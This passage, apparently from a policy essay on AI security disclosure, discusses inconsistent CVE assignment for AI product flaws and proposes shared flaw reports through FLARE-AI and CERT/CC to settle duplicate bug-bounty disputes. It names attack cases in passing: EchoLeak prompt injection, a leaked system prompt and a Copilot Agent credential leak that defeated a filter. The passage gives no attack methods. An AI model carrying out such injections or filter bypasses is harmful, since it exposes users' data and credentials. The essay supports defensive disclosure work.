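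These decisions don't appear to follow a consistent rule. Prompt injection doesn't explain them, because EchoLeak has an identifier while the misread address, an ordinary coding error, had none. Where the software runs doesn't explain them either. Microsoft lists a CVE for EchoLeak, which affected a service on its own servers, while Claude Code runs on users' computers. Companies seem to have broad freedom to decide whether a repair deserves a public record.

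A clearer rule would be to assign a CVE whenever a company changes an AI product to stop an attack that crosses a security boundary, whether or not the attack uses a model. Under that rule, Russell's leaked system prompt wouldn't qualify, but the misread address certainly would. The Copilot Agent leak probably would too once GitHub restricted access to the credentials, because the leak defeated a filter GitHub had built.

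Even so, CVEs would help with only some duplicate disputes. A company normally publishes a record after it has a fix, so a researcher couldn't use one to check a report that is still open. If retraining only makes a weakness rarer, the company may never have a fixed version to announce. A public notice describing the weakness and the remaining risk would suit that case better.

#### Shared flaw reports

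In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws that a researcher could send to every organisation that needed it. Their later FLARE-AI form implements much of this proposal, and its connection to CERT/CC's coordination platform could also help in disputes.

If a researcher sends her report to CERT/CC as well as the company, she has a dated record that the company doesn't control. A standard form would make two reports easier to compare, because both researchers would have answered the same questions about the model, the method and the harm. CERT/CC's staff could then tell the second researcher whether the reports appeared to match, without showing her the first one.

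This would work only when the earlier reporter had also sent a copy to the coordinator. It wouldn't reveal flaws that a company's own staff had found, or reports sent only to the company, and those probably account for most duplicates. Companies would also keep control of their rewards. CERT/CC could confirm that a researcher was the first to report a flaw through its platform, but the company could still reply that it had known about the flaw for months, and she would again need to see its records.
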